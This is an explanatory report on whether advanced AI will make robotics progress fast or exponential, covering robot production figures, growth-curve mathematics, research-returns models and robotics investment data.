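# Will advanced AI make robotics progress fast, and will that progress be exponential?

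## What is being forecast, and what "fast but not exponential" means

Robotics is the engineering of machines that sense their surroundings and physically act on them. Robots have worked in factories since the 1960s, and tens of millions of small ones now vacuum floors. But no robot can yet do the range of manual work that an ordinary labourer can in places that haven't been set up for robots. Many forecasters expect advanced AI to close that gap quickly, because AI systems could do much of the research and the market for machines that can replace manual workers would be enormous. They disagree about how quickly this will happen, and about whether progress will compound by a steady percentage each year, compound by a rising percentage, or start fast and then slow down.

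### What a robot consists of

Every robot has sensors, motors and something that connects the two. The sensors include cameras, encoders that read the angle of each joint, and inertial sensors that register tilt and acceleration. Some robots also measure the force at a joint or the pressure on a fingertip. An electric motor spins fast but produces little turning force, or torque, so engineers put a reducer between the motor and the joint. The reducer is a precision gearbox that trades speed for torque, which lets a small motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for the research group Epoch AI.

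A robot's policy is the program or trained network that turns sensor readings into movements. For a traditional factory arm, engineers had to write out every motion in advance, at great expense, because the arm could not see or make decisions. Many newer policies are neural networks, including vision-language-action models, which are large networks that take camera images and a written instruction ("fold the towel") and output the robot's movements. Training data for such networks often comes from teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot from a distance while a computer records the images and motor commands. People also use teleoperation to do work directly. Binder (2026) notes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that operators have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. A coding agent is a language model that writes, runs and revises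 programs on its own to reach a set goal. It can write a robot's control software or run experiments for the people who design the robot.

Most of the figures in the debate are about five kinds of robot. The production numbers below are Denain and Rivière's estimates for 2025, and the doubling times are based on the trend from 2022 to 2025.

| Kind | Main uses today | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
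|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial arm | Electronics and car factories | 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Wheeled robot | Mostly vacuum cleaners, some lawn mowers | 33 million | about 3.5 years |
| Drone | Flight, with a recent surge in military use | 16 million | about 2.7 years |
| Quadruped (four legs) | Inspection, security, surveillance | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Humanoid (human shape) | Research, marketing, reception of visitors | 16,000 | 6 months |

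### Four quantities that forecasts confuse

A claim that "robotics will double every year" doesn't specify what doubles. It could mean that what robots can do, how many robots manufacturers make, or how fast research moves doubles each year, or that the cost of a robot halves. These four can follow quite different curves in the same decade.

Output is the easiest measure to count, but humanoid robots show that it can be a poor guide to ability. Yu's *Humanoid robot shipments top 22,000 in 1H26 as industrial use gains ground* (2026) puts worldwide shipments at over 22,000 for the first half of 2026. The nine-month total was over 38,000, with over 16,000 in the third quarter, according to *Мировые поставки гуманоидных роботов превысили 38 000 экземпляров* (2026), in which the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reports figures from the firm Counterpoint Research. If the fourth quarter only matches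 the third, the year's total will be about 54,000. That is more than three times Denain and Rivière's estimate for 2025, but less than the fourfold rise that a six-month doubling time implies.

Service work drove most of that growth, with robots receiving visitors in shops and amusement parks. Counterpoint's analyst still found mainly trial projects in factories and warehouses. Denain and Rivière attribute most purchases to research and marketing, since most of the robots can do little useful work. AgiBot, the largest maker, said in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026) that building a working prototype, designing a robot for mass production and setting up a supply chain are "entirely separate challenges".

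Installations of the older industrial arms are growing far more slowly, from a much larger base. Factories installed 542,000 industrial robots in 2024, more than double the number a decade earlier (Xinhua, *China leads global industrial robot market with record installations*, 2025). The International Federation of Robotics' yearly count, IFR (2026), put installations in 2025 at over 600,000, up 11 per cent, and the number of robots at work at 5 million, up 9 per cent. Growth of 11 per cent a year, if it held, would be exponential in the strict sense, but installations would take between six and seven years to double, which few people would call an explosion.

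Robots can get cheaper without becoming more capable. In *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2025) traced many cheap robot parts to other products. Smartphones lowered the price of small cameras and motion sensors, electric scooters lowered the price of strong brushless motors and battery cells, and household appliances lowered the price of processors, which now cost about $3. Chinese makers of four-legged robots have undercut the American firm Boston Dynamics by over 90 per cent, and an entry-level machine sells for about $1,600.

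Robot capability has no natural unit, and the choice of unit can change the shape of the curve. Suppose a robot fails at one task in ten, and engineers halve that failure rate every year. Its success rate rises from 90 per cent to 95, 97.5 and 98.75, and seems to level off, while its average number of tasks per failure grows exponentially, from 10 to 20, 40 and 80. The same problem came up with self-driving cars. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate in Asterisk magazine between the AI researcher Cotra and the technology journalist Lee, Lee recalls that the software of Waymo, Google's driverless taxi company, handled 99 per cent of cases correctly ten years earlier, and that the time it would take to reach 99.99 per cent proved very hard to predict. That improvement adds less than one percentage point to the success rate but cuts failures by a factor of a hundred.

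If laboratories produce improvements of equal size at a steady pace, ability rises in a straight line. If AI systems make those laboratories ten times as fast, and then no faster, ability still rises in a straight line, but one ten times as steep. The line bends upwards only if the speed-up keeps growing or each improvement is larger than the one before. Whether either happens depends on the returns to research, meaning how much progress an added unit of effort brings.

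The pace of research also varies with the age of an idea. Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, estimates that a new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. A "gold rush" often follows, with major variations on the idea arriving about every six months. A growth rate measured only during the gold rush will not hold for the whole path from idea to product.

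Gains in one of the four quantities can also make up for weakness in another. Lee, who is sceptical of short timelines, grants that very cheap and reliable humanoids with poor hands could still do most tasks, perhaps after people redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs. A rapid rise in output could therefore matter a good deal even if dexterity hardly improved.

### The shapes of growth

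In the table below, x is the quantity and t is time in years. The other letters are constants.

| Shape | Rule | Yearly percentage growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | x = a + bt: the same amount every year | Falls | Lengthens |
| Polynomial | x = at^k, with k above 1: a larger amount every year | Falls, roughly as k/t | Lengthens |
| Exponential | x = a · 2^(t/d) | Constant | Constant, at d years |
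| Faster than exponential | For example x = a/(T − t) | Rises | Shortens |
| S-shaped | Growth rate g(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling | Nearly constant, then falls to zero | Nearly constant, then lengthens until doubling stops |

Sub-exponential growth includes linear growth, polynomial growth and the later part of an S-curve. In each case the yearly percentage increase falls, even when the yearly absolute increase is still rising. The formula given for faster-than-exponential growth goes to infinity at the date T, so no physical quantity can follow it all the way to T.

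An S-curve looks almost exactly like an exponential while the quantity being measured is far below its ceiling, so it is hard to tell from early data which one is happening. An industry can also go through several S-curves in a row. For example, sales of industrial robot arms plateaued for a long time before China's factory expansion set off new growth in the 2010s.

People often use "exponential" to mean "very fast", but the two are different. For example, two quantities both start at 1. One grows exponentially, doubling every five years (about 15 per cent a year), and the other adds 1 every year.

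| Year | 0 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 23 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every five years | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 24.3 | 64 | 256 |
| Adds 1 a year | 1 | 6 | 11 | 16 | 21 | 24 | 31 | 41 |

After ten years the exponential quantity stands at 4 and the linear one at 11. The exponential quantity overtakes the linear one only around year 23, and its lead then grows without limit. "Fast" describes how much a quantity grows in a given period, while "exponential" means that it grows by the same percentage each year. Someone who doesn't expect robotics to grow exponentially may therefore expect more progress by 2036 than someone who does.

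*Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) describes a real case of growth that is exponential but slow. In 2001 a quantum computer found the prime factors of 15, which has four binary digits. By late 2024 the record was a number with 35 binary digits, so the size of the number had doubled 31 times in 23 years. The smallest numbers used to protect internet traffic have 1,024 binary digits, and Brooks estimates that this kind of growth could take another 500 years to reach them. (Dividing the 989 remaining doublings by the past rate gives over 700 years.) The choice of unit matters here too, because the record has grown exponentially in the size of the number but linearly in its digits.

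Brooks offers SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket as an example of fast growth. Its total launches rose from 46 to 582 in eight years, about 38 per cent a year, which he considers very high for any complex technology. Economists' vocabulary can add to the confusion between the speed of growth and its shape. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) defines "explosive growth" as growth of world output by more than 30 per cent a year. This definition sets only a minimum speed, so a curve of any shape can meet it for a while.

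### Three positions

Forecasters often disagree only about dates. Scientific American's *Why Humanoid Robots Still Can’t Survive in the Real World* contrasts two forecasts. In March 2025 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, called general-purpose humanoids a "few-years-away problem". Six months later Brooks predicted that the first profitable deployment of humanoids with even minimal dexterity was more than ten years away. Such forecasts reflect three broader positions.

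Brooks is the best-known proponent of the view that robotics will make **slow progress**. He has built robots for decades, and one of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain far below that of human hands beyond 2036, for reasons of touch, safety and the pace at which industries adopt hardware. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (2026), he keeps 2030 as the earliest date for dexterous hands to be generally available and hopes for them by 2040. He accepts that single quantities can rise quickly, as his rocket example shows, but objects that forecasters take the speed of research or publicity and apply it to deployment.

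Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* sets out the view that robotics progress would be fast but limited by physical steps. Powerful AI would design better training methods, simulations and materials, so engineers would need fewer rounds of building and testing. Someone would still have to make a new tactile sensor, for example, and see whether it survives a month of hard use. Once AI had removed the other delays, prototyping and real-world tests would set the pace.

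A commenter on the essay objects that people learn to steer an unfamiliar teleoperated robot within hours, so a sufficiently capable AI should manage the same without years of research on robot policies. The objection is persuasive for any task that teleoperated robots can already do, but much less so for tasks that need better robot hands.

Few authors call their position "fast but not exponential", and the Inference essay does not propose a particular curve. Several production forecasts nevertheless have that shape. In one of their scenarios, Denain and Rivière assume that the doubling time for humanoids will lengthen from six months to about nine by the end of 2027, when output would still be multiplying by about two and a half each year. Reuters' *US humanoid robot production could hit 400,000 by 2030 as deployment ramps* (2026) reports a J.P. Morgan forecast that American factories will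 produce 300,000 to 400,000 humanoids in 2030 and about 1.5 million in 2035. American output would then double every two to three years between those dates, far more slowly than world output does now.

**Explosive growth.** *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes an economy in which robots and automated factories build more robots and factories. If technology stayed the same, this economy would grow exponentially, by a constant percentage each year. As robots became cheaper to make, that percentage would rise, so growth would be faster than exponential. Forethought labels the piece a rough note and expresses limited confidence in its methods.

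Binder assumes AI that can do all human cognitive work, allows for no new technology, and calculates that a fully automated economy could double its physical output about once a year. A forum user who reposted *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026), an interview with Binder, objected that the analysis shows such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is.

Binder's forecast is conditional on advanced AI, and he writes that nobody knows whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. Robot hands could therefore still be poor in 2036, as Brooks predicts, without refuting Binder's forecast. They disagree about what happens after such AI arrives. Brooks holds that the technologies that reshaped the world economy each took over fifty years of continuous deployment at scale, while Binder expects total production to double within several years of the AI's arrival.

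## How research effort turns into progress

If AI systems took over much of robotics research, the field would have far more research effort than people can supply. How much faster robots would then improve depends on the returns to that effort. Economists usually describe these returns with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to explain the growth of whole economies:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^φ

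A is the level of technology, and dA/dt is how much it rises per year. L is research effort, such as the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets the scale.

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how well researchers work in parallel. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. At λ = 0.5, they make only 1.4 times as much, because they duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results. Economists call this loss "stepping on toes".

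The exponent φ (phi) measures how past progress affects new progress. A good robot simulator helps engineers with every later design, which raises φ. But engineers also tend to make the easy discoveries first, which lowers it. With constant research effort, technology improves by the same amount every year if φ is 0, and by the same percentage if φ is 1. Between 0 and 1, the yearly amount grows while the yearly percentage shrinks.

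### Progress with constant effort

Suppose research effort stays constant, and write c for δL^λ. The equation becomes dA/dt = cA^φ. Dividing both sides by A^φ and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives, for any φ below 1:

A = [A₀^(1−φ) + (1−φ)ct]^(1/(1−φ))

After a long time, the starting level hardly matters, and A grows in proportion to t^(1/(1−φ)). That is t if φ is 0, t² if φ is 0.5 and t⁵ if φ is 0.8. The percentage growth rate is c/A^(1−φ), which falls as A rises. So as long as φ is below 1, constant effort can produce fast or slow progress, but never exponential progress.

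For example, if λ = 1, φ = 0.5, δL = 0.2 and A starts at 1, the formula reduces to A = (1 + 0.1t)². With ten times the effort, it becomes A = (1 + t)². Each growth rate below is the yearly rate at that moment.

| Year | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, original effort | 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4 | 9 |
| Growth rate | 20% | 18% | 13% | 10% | 6.7% |
| A, ten times the effort | 1 | 4 | 36 | 121 | 441 |
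| Growth rate | 200% | 100% | 33% | 18% | 9.5% |

The larger effort achieves in ten years what the original effort would achieve in a hundred. Technology's growth rate under the larger effort still falls from the first day, and after ten years it is lower than the rate at which the original effort began. In the long run both growth rates approach 2/t, where t is the number of years elapsed. The extra researchers therefore raise the growth rate only temporarily, though technology stays permanently more advanced than it would have been without them.

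This example assumes that researchers never get in each other's way. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) found a λ of about 0.4 for people working on Stockfish, an open-source chess program. At that value, ten times the researchers would make only 2.5 times as much progress at first, and A would reach 12 after ten years instead of 121. The effect of extra money can be even smaller. In *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, the central λ for spending on software research is only 0.14, because extra money brings in proportionally less extra labour. With ten times the budget, A would then reach less than 6 after ten years.

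### When progress increases research effort

Better technology can also increase research effort. Suppose L rises in proportion to A^β, so that a 1 per cent rise in technology increases effort by about β per cent. Putting this into the equation gives:

dA/dt = c · A^(φ + λβ)

With feedback, growth is exponential only if the sum φ + λβ, rather than φ alone, is exactly 1. The percentage growth rate falls if the sum is below 1 and rises if it is above 1. The table shows the earlier example with feedback of different strengths and the same initial growth of 20 per cent.

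| β | φ + λβ | A after ten years | Growth rate after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 10% |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 5.1 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 7.4 | 20% |
| 0.75 | 1.25 | 16 | 40% |
| 1 | 1.5 | Infinite | Infinite |

After ten years, the exponential case reaches 7.4, while ten times the effort with no feedback reaches 121. The exponential case takes about 36 years to catch up.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the feedback with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers make the software twice as efficient, so the same computers can run two AI researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the one after that requires 18, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling requires only three papers, it takes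 a month and a half, and each later doubling is shorter still. In that case, the number of doublings would reach infinity after eight months.

In another of Forethought's examples, the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 35 per cent longer than the last. Software would still become about 30 times better in just under a year.

Exponential growth doesn't always need this exact balance, because effort can also grow for reasons outside the field. If L grows by a steady n per cent a year, A's growth rate settles at λn/(1−φ) per cent. At that rate, the gain from extra researchers offsets the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2022) uses this relationship to explain the long-run growth of economies. He argues that the United States grew faster than its long-run rate for over fifty years, partly because education improved and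 a rising share of the world's effort went into research.

This outside route matters a good deal for robotics because the AI systems that would do the research improve mostly through AI research and new chips, not through better robots. Progress in robotics could still increase research effort, for example if sales paid for more engineers or robots ran experiments, but β might be small. If so, robotics would progress exponentially as long as the supply of AI research effort kept growing exponentially, and more slowly once that supply levelled off.

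Each of the three positions on the future of robotics amounts to a claim about the sum φ + λβ, together with a claim about effort:

- Brooks's expectation of slow progress fits a sum well below 1 and only a modest rise in useful effort, because more researchers can't do much to hurry safety work or the adoption of hardware.
- The view that progress will be fast but limited by physical steps also fits a sum below 1, but with a very large rise in effort. Its curve has the same shape as Brooks's and is much steeper.
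- Explosive growth needs a sum above 1. If technology stands still and robots only build more robots, the number of robots takes the place of A and the sum is 1, which is why Binder's economy doubles at a steady rate.

The first two positions could therefore agree completely on the exponents and still disagree by decades about dates.

### The work that AI can't speed up

A robotics research cycle includes work that AI may do very quickly, such as programming, and work that takes physical time, such as machining a part. Amdahl's law, which computer scientists use to calculate how much faster a program can run, gives the effect on the whole cycle. Suppose the cycle takes one unit of time, and AI speeds up a share s of it by a factor k. That share now takes s/k, and the rest still takes 1 − s. The whole cycle therefore speeds up by a factor of:

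1 / ((1 − s) + s/k)

However large k becomes, the speed-up can never exceed 1/(1 − s).

| Share of work that AI speeds up | AI 10 times as fast | AI 100 times as fast | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 80% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Suppose a team takes ten weeks to improve a gripper, spending six on design and programming and four on making the parts and testing how they wear. If AI makes the design and programming a hundred times faster, the cycle still takes just over four weeks, so the team works about two and a half times as fast. To match the tenfold effort in the earlier example, AI would have to cut the time for 90 per cent of the cycle to almost nothing.

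The team could get around this limit by using better predictions to skip some physical tests, as the Inference Magazine essay forecasts, and by testing ten grippers at once. But when ten tests run at the same time, the team can't use the results of one to improve the next, so ten times the testing would usually bring less than ten times the progress, a loss that λ measures.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit within AI research. In one example, a system needs computing power for two processes, and AI can improve only one of them. If both need the same amount at the start, even making that one a hundred times more efficient makes the whole system less than twice as efficient. The paper calls this a "growth spurt", because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. In robotics,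 control software could improve like this until the robot's hands became the main obstacle.

Delay slows the feedback as well. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) adds to the model the delay before an improvement increases research ability. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, put this delay at about three months for AI software, the time it takes to train a new model. A new chip design takes many months to have its full effect, because factories must first produce enough chips, and a new chip factory takes years to build. A loop that runs through new robot hardware would also have to wait for people to design, make and install the machines. If each generation of robots doubled research ability and took two years to arrive, ability would double every two years, even if the software loop ran much faster.

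### Estimates of research returns

Researchers often combine the two exponents into one number, r = λ/(1−φ), which is roughly how many times technology doubles when research effort doubles. The condition for faster-than-exponential growth is then rβ > 1.

The best-known evidence is *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which found that research productivity had fallen sharply across many industries, products and firms. For instance, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

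Chips nevertheless improved exponentially. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, computing power per chip rose by a factor of one million between 1971 and 2011, while investment rose by a factor of 18. That is about 20 doublings of computing power for a little over four of investment, or an r of nearly 5. With λ set at 1, the growth equation implies that if effort had stayed at its 1971 level, chips would have become several hundred times better by 2011 instead of a million times, and the doubling time would have lengthened from two years to about eight.

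Forethought collected estimates for software, most of them from Epoch AI, and compared them with hardware.

| Field | Doublings of performance or efficiency per doubling of research |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Data efficiency of reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4, very roughly |
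| AI chips, 2006–2022 | about 5 |
| Computing hardware over a longer period | about 7 |

For AI software as a whole, Forethought's best guess is 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the amount of computing hardware stops growing. Davidson and colleagues estimate 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and give the software loop about an even chance of accelerating by itself. The threshold for acceleration is about 1, because doubling software efficiency lets the same chips run about twice as many AI researchers. Nearly every range includes that threshold, so we can't tell from the data whether AI software progress would speed up or slow down.

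Cunningham and colleagues put the return at about 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have been roughly tripling every year. They calculate that one more point on Epoch's index of AI capabilities must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent for AI progress to accelerate without further growth in staff or computing power. They estimate that the actual gain has been about 9 per cent since coding agents arrived. By this rough calculation the loop doesn't yet sustain itself, although they think it is getting stronger.

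Nobody seems to have published a comparable estimate for robotics. Davidson and colleagues describe robotics as a relatively slow area of AI, but slow progress alone is weak evidence that r is low, because a field with high returns will also progress slowly if its research effort is small or hardly grows. Low returns would be the better explanation only if effort had risen sharply and robots had barely improved.

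The threshold for robotics is probably higher than for AI software. If doubling the level of robot technology raised research effort by only 15 per cent, β would be 0.2, and r would have to exceed 5 for growth to be faster than exponential. Returns would then have to be at least as good as those for computer chips, which are among the highest on record.

### Objections to the model

The chip evidence depends on which companies economists count. The blog Nintil points out that including Intel makes the fall in research productivity much steeper, and suggests that some companies may have become worse at research. If so, φ for chips would be higher than estimated from these figures, and research that is better run, possibly by AI, could recover some of the lost productivity.

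In another objection, a comment in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find by the equation Bloom and colleagues use, but questions why that equation should be the benchmark. The equation treats a constant percentage gain from constant effort as normal, so any smaller gain counts as a decline. Engineers who added the same number of useful robot skills each year would appear less productive over time, because each addition would be a smaller percentage of the total.

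The exponents also depend on how technology is measured. Squaring the measure, for example, changes φ. Erdil and colleagues note that researchers can't always tell whether a measure, its logarithm or its exponential belongs in the equation. Measuring robots by success rate or by tasks completed per failure could therefore give very different values of φ.

Research effort is hard to measure too. Bloom and colleagues wanted to include the falling price of light, but couldn't decide which research to count, since electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs had all contributed. Robotics has the same problem, since sales of smartphones and scooters paid for much of the progress in robot parts. A count of robotics researchers would miss the research behind those parts and overstate the returns to research. Erdil and colleagues report that in many cases no measure of effort explains progress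 significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

Different statistical methods give different exponents, even with the same data. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists earlier estimates from whole economies, including a study by Porter and Stern in which a single exponent ranges from 0.02 to 1.19. That range is too wide to show which of the growth shapes applies.

Past estimates may also credit researchers with gains that came from other inputs. Forethought warns that AI software improved while computing power was growing rapidly, so some of the progress may have come from the extra experiments that new hardware allowed. In robotics, the other inputs would include test robots and recorded movements. If those didn't grow along with the number of AI researchers, the returns to research could be much lower than in the past.

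The exponents may not stay constant either. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) raises the possibility that a fast-growing population of AI researchers might first take on the tasks that are easiest to divide. The remaining tasks would be harder to share out, so λ would fall as the population grew. Economists measured λ while research effort rose by a few per cent a year, and their estimates may not hold if effort rises a hundredfold.

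AI research effort may not transfer fully to robotics. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that improve AI algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the wider economy. They show that the narrow abilities could accelerate without the broad ones, for example if the broad ones lacked training data. AI might then become extremely good at optimising software, where a computer can check each result within minutes, but contribute much less to designing and testing robots.

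## What money and competition can speed up

Robotics doesn't have to wait for AI researchers to get more research effort, because investors and governments can pay for more people and equipment now. Many forecasters expect them to pay for a great deal, by an argument with four premises:

1. Physical work is a very large market.
2. A robot that could do this work well would win much of that market.
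3. The prospect of winning it draws money and skilled people into robotics.
4. Their effort brings progress quickly.

### The market for physical work

Denain and Rivière point out that billions of people do physical work, and they expect nearly unlimited demand for a robot that could replace a worker at a fraction of the cost. If two billion people do such work, and robots took over 1% of the jobs for $5,000 a year each, 20 million robots would bring in $100 billion a year. But many of the world's manual workers earn very little, so a robot would have to be very cheap to compete for most of these jobs.

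A general-purpose robot would also have to compete with specialised machines. Edwards (2026) writes in *Humanoids won't scale on factory floors until costs drop* that the best humanoids in parcel sorting make about 1,000 picks an hour in controlled conditions, while specialised robots make between 1,300 and nearly 3,000. Edwards is the technology chief of a company that automates parcel handling, so he has an interest in the comparison. The comparison also applies mainly to high-volume work, where a customer can afford a machine that does only one job. Humanoids have a better chance where the work varies a lot or where there is too little of it to justify buying a specialised machine.

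Investment in humanoids and the AI models that control them rose about sixtyfold between 2021 and 2025. The size of the market can't by itself explain that rise, because manual work was worth about as much in 2021 as in 2025. Investors seem to have changed their minds about whether anyone can build a capable robot, mostly because of progress in AI. They could change their minds again if robots disappoint them.

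### Who is paying for robotics

The table shows yearly investment in robotics companies in the Americas, Europe and Israel, in billions of dollars. The figures come from *State of Robotics* (2026), a survey by F-Prime, a venture capital firm that invests in such companies.

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All robotics, including driverless vehicles | 18.9 | 13.0 | 8.5 | 19.9 | 20.4 |
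| Humanoids and general AI models for robots | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2.0 | 6.1 |

Total investment in robotics reached a record in 2025, but was only 8 per cent higher than in 2021. Funding for driverless vehicles fell from $8.4 billion in 2024 to $0.9 billion in 2025, while investment in all other robotics rose by about 70 per cent. Military robots received $6.3 billion, more than six times as much as in 2023, and F-Prime attributes the latest growth to government demand. Some of the military work may produce better motors and sensors for all kinds of robots, but much of it won't help robots do household tasks such as loading a dishwasher.

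Nearly all the extra money went to a few companies. F-Prime found that rounds of $50 million or more accounted for the whole increase since 2023, while early and mid-sized rounds had been flat for five years. The data company PitchBook recorded about 250 robotics deals in every quarter of 2025, although the quarterly total invested ranged from $4 billion to $11.9 billion. A few companies can therefore run much larger experiments, but investors are not backing many more separate attempts.

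Companies in China working on "embodied AI", the usual term there for AI that controls robots, raised $13.8 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Yicai's *China's Embodied AI Financing Jumps Five Times to Nearly USD14 Billion* (2026). That was five times as much as a year earlier, in more than twice as many deals. Most of the money went into AI models, training data collection, and the ability to deliver products.

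The Chinese state is one of the investors. Its National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund has bought into robot makers including Galbot and Deep Robotics, and investors backed by local governments, such as Shenzhen Capital Group, have funded at least 12 companies. State-owned carmakers have invested too. A government that wants a domestic robot industry may keep paying after private investors lose patience, which would make research steadier. But national rivalry can waste effort, because companies on each side have to solve the same problems separately. Edwards mentions that the American communications regulator recently moved to ban imports of Chinese humanoids on national security grounds.

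Counts of investment rounds leave out the research that large technology companies pay for from their own budgets. Brooks, in *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, puts their spending on humanoids in the tens of billions of dollars. He gives no breakdown. He says that companies have announced less about humanoids than about generative AI, so he also bases his view on which of them try to hire his employees and academic friends. Google's AI laboratory DeepMind is working on the AI for Apollo, a humanoid from the American company Apptronik, and will receive some of the first production models of Boston Dynamics' Atlas. Tesla is converting car production lines in California to make its Optimus humanoid, with a target of a million a year. In China, the internet companies Meituan, Tencent, Alibaba and JD.com have all invested in robot start-ups.

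Start-up investors usually get their money back when the start-up lists on a stock exchange or a larger company buys it. Ten robotics companies listed in Hong Kong in the first half of 2026, and another 16 were waiting for approval. But Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026) reports that by September, Boston Dynamics had shelved a listing and Chinese regulators were slowing the rush of humanoid companies to the stock market. Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume* adds that, according to a senior official at its owner, Hyundai, Boston Dynamics shelved the listing because customers had not yet deployed its Atlas robot on a large scale and it was still losing money. If investors can't sell their shares, they will probably put less into the next group of start-ups.

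### How research responds to market size

Economists have studied the link between markets and research most closely in medicine. In *Market Size in Innovation* (2004), Acemoglu and Linn estimated changes in the size of drug markets from changes in the age of the American population rather than from sales, because a good new drug creates its own sales. People of different ages take different kinds of drugs, so as the large post-war generation aged, some drug markets grew and others shrank for reasons unrelated to scientific progress. Acemoglu and Linn found that a 1 per cent larger potential market for a kind of drug led to about 4 to 6 per cent more new drugs of that kind.

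Using newer data and methods, *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) found a much weaker response. It estimated that a 1 per cent larger expected market leads to only 0.23 per cent more new drugs. At that rate, a market ten times as large would produce 1.7 times as many new drugs, and one a hundred times as large 2.9 times as many. The paper calculated that the industry needs about $2.5 billion of extra revenue for each additional drug.

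Both studies support the premise that larger markets attract research that leads to new products. Their estimates of the effect's size differ too much for either to be usable for robotics. Drug companies also work in an established industry and know roughly how to develop and test a product and who will pay for it, while a company trying to build a dexterous robot doesn't yet know whether its approach can work. If drug companies just moved scientists from shrinking markets to growing ones, the growth of research in a single market would overstate how much total research can grow.

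### Who buys humanoids today

If customers were already buying humanoids for useful work, sales could pay for more research. Customers bought about 7,000 humanoids for industrial and professional use in 2025, according to the International Federation of Robotics' first count of humanoids, made in 2026 and reported in Reuters' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide*. Denain and Rivière's estimate of 16,000 is for production rather than sales. The federation's count also excludes consumer and military robots, and covers only machines that can operate autonomously in places designed for people. The federation's total for all professional service robots, including cleaning and transport machines, was almost 250,000, up 24 per cent (International Federation of Robotics, 2026).

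Many of the 7,000 humanoids did no productive work. Susanne Bieller, the federation's secretary general, told Reuters that research institutions bought many of them, as did companies that used them to generate data for AI models. Carmakers, among the earliest industrial customers, were testing "single-digit or sometimes double-digit numbers" per plant. Denain and Rivière likewise think most buyers want humanoids for research or marketing. Some of these sales also depend on the investment boom, because a start-up that raises money to train an AI model may spend part of it on another company's robots.

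A few trials provide better evidence of usefulness. A humanoid from the American company Figure worked for 1,250 hours at a BMW factory, roughly seven months of full-time work for one person, and loaded over 90,000 parts, or about 72 an hour. BMW has since said it will deploy the next model. A repeat order after a trial is stronger evidence than a first purchase because the customer knows what the robot can do, but one factory is a very small part of the market.

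Investors are paying for much larger future sales. The share price of one listed Chinese humanoid maker in F-Prime's survey more than doubled in a year, although its revenue grew by only 12 per cent, to $210 million, and it was making heavy losses. Bank of America expects manufacturers to ship 90,000 humanoids in 2026. They shipped about 38,000 in the first nine months by Counterpoint's count, so to meet that forecast they would need to ship over three times as many in the fourth quarter as in the third.

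### What extra money can't buy

Brooks doubts that the spending will bring rapid progress. He expects people to "regret how much capital they have spent" on humanoids, because physical systems take decades to deploy at scale. *An MIT roboticist who cofounded bankrupt Roomba maker iRobot* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) quotes him predicting that the money will disappear into attempts to get "any performance" from today's designs. He also suspects that the field would get closer to its goals with a fifth of the money if it all went to university researchers. Liu Yinghang, a partner at a Chinese investment consultancy, told Yicai that robots limited to demonstrations, marketing and research would have only short-term commercial value, and that the bubble would grow as valuations rose.

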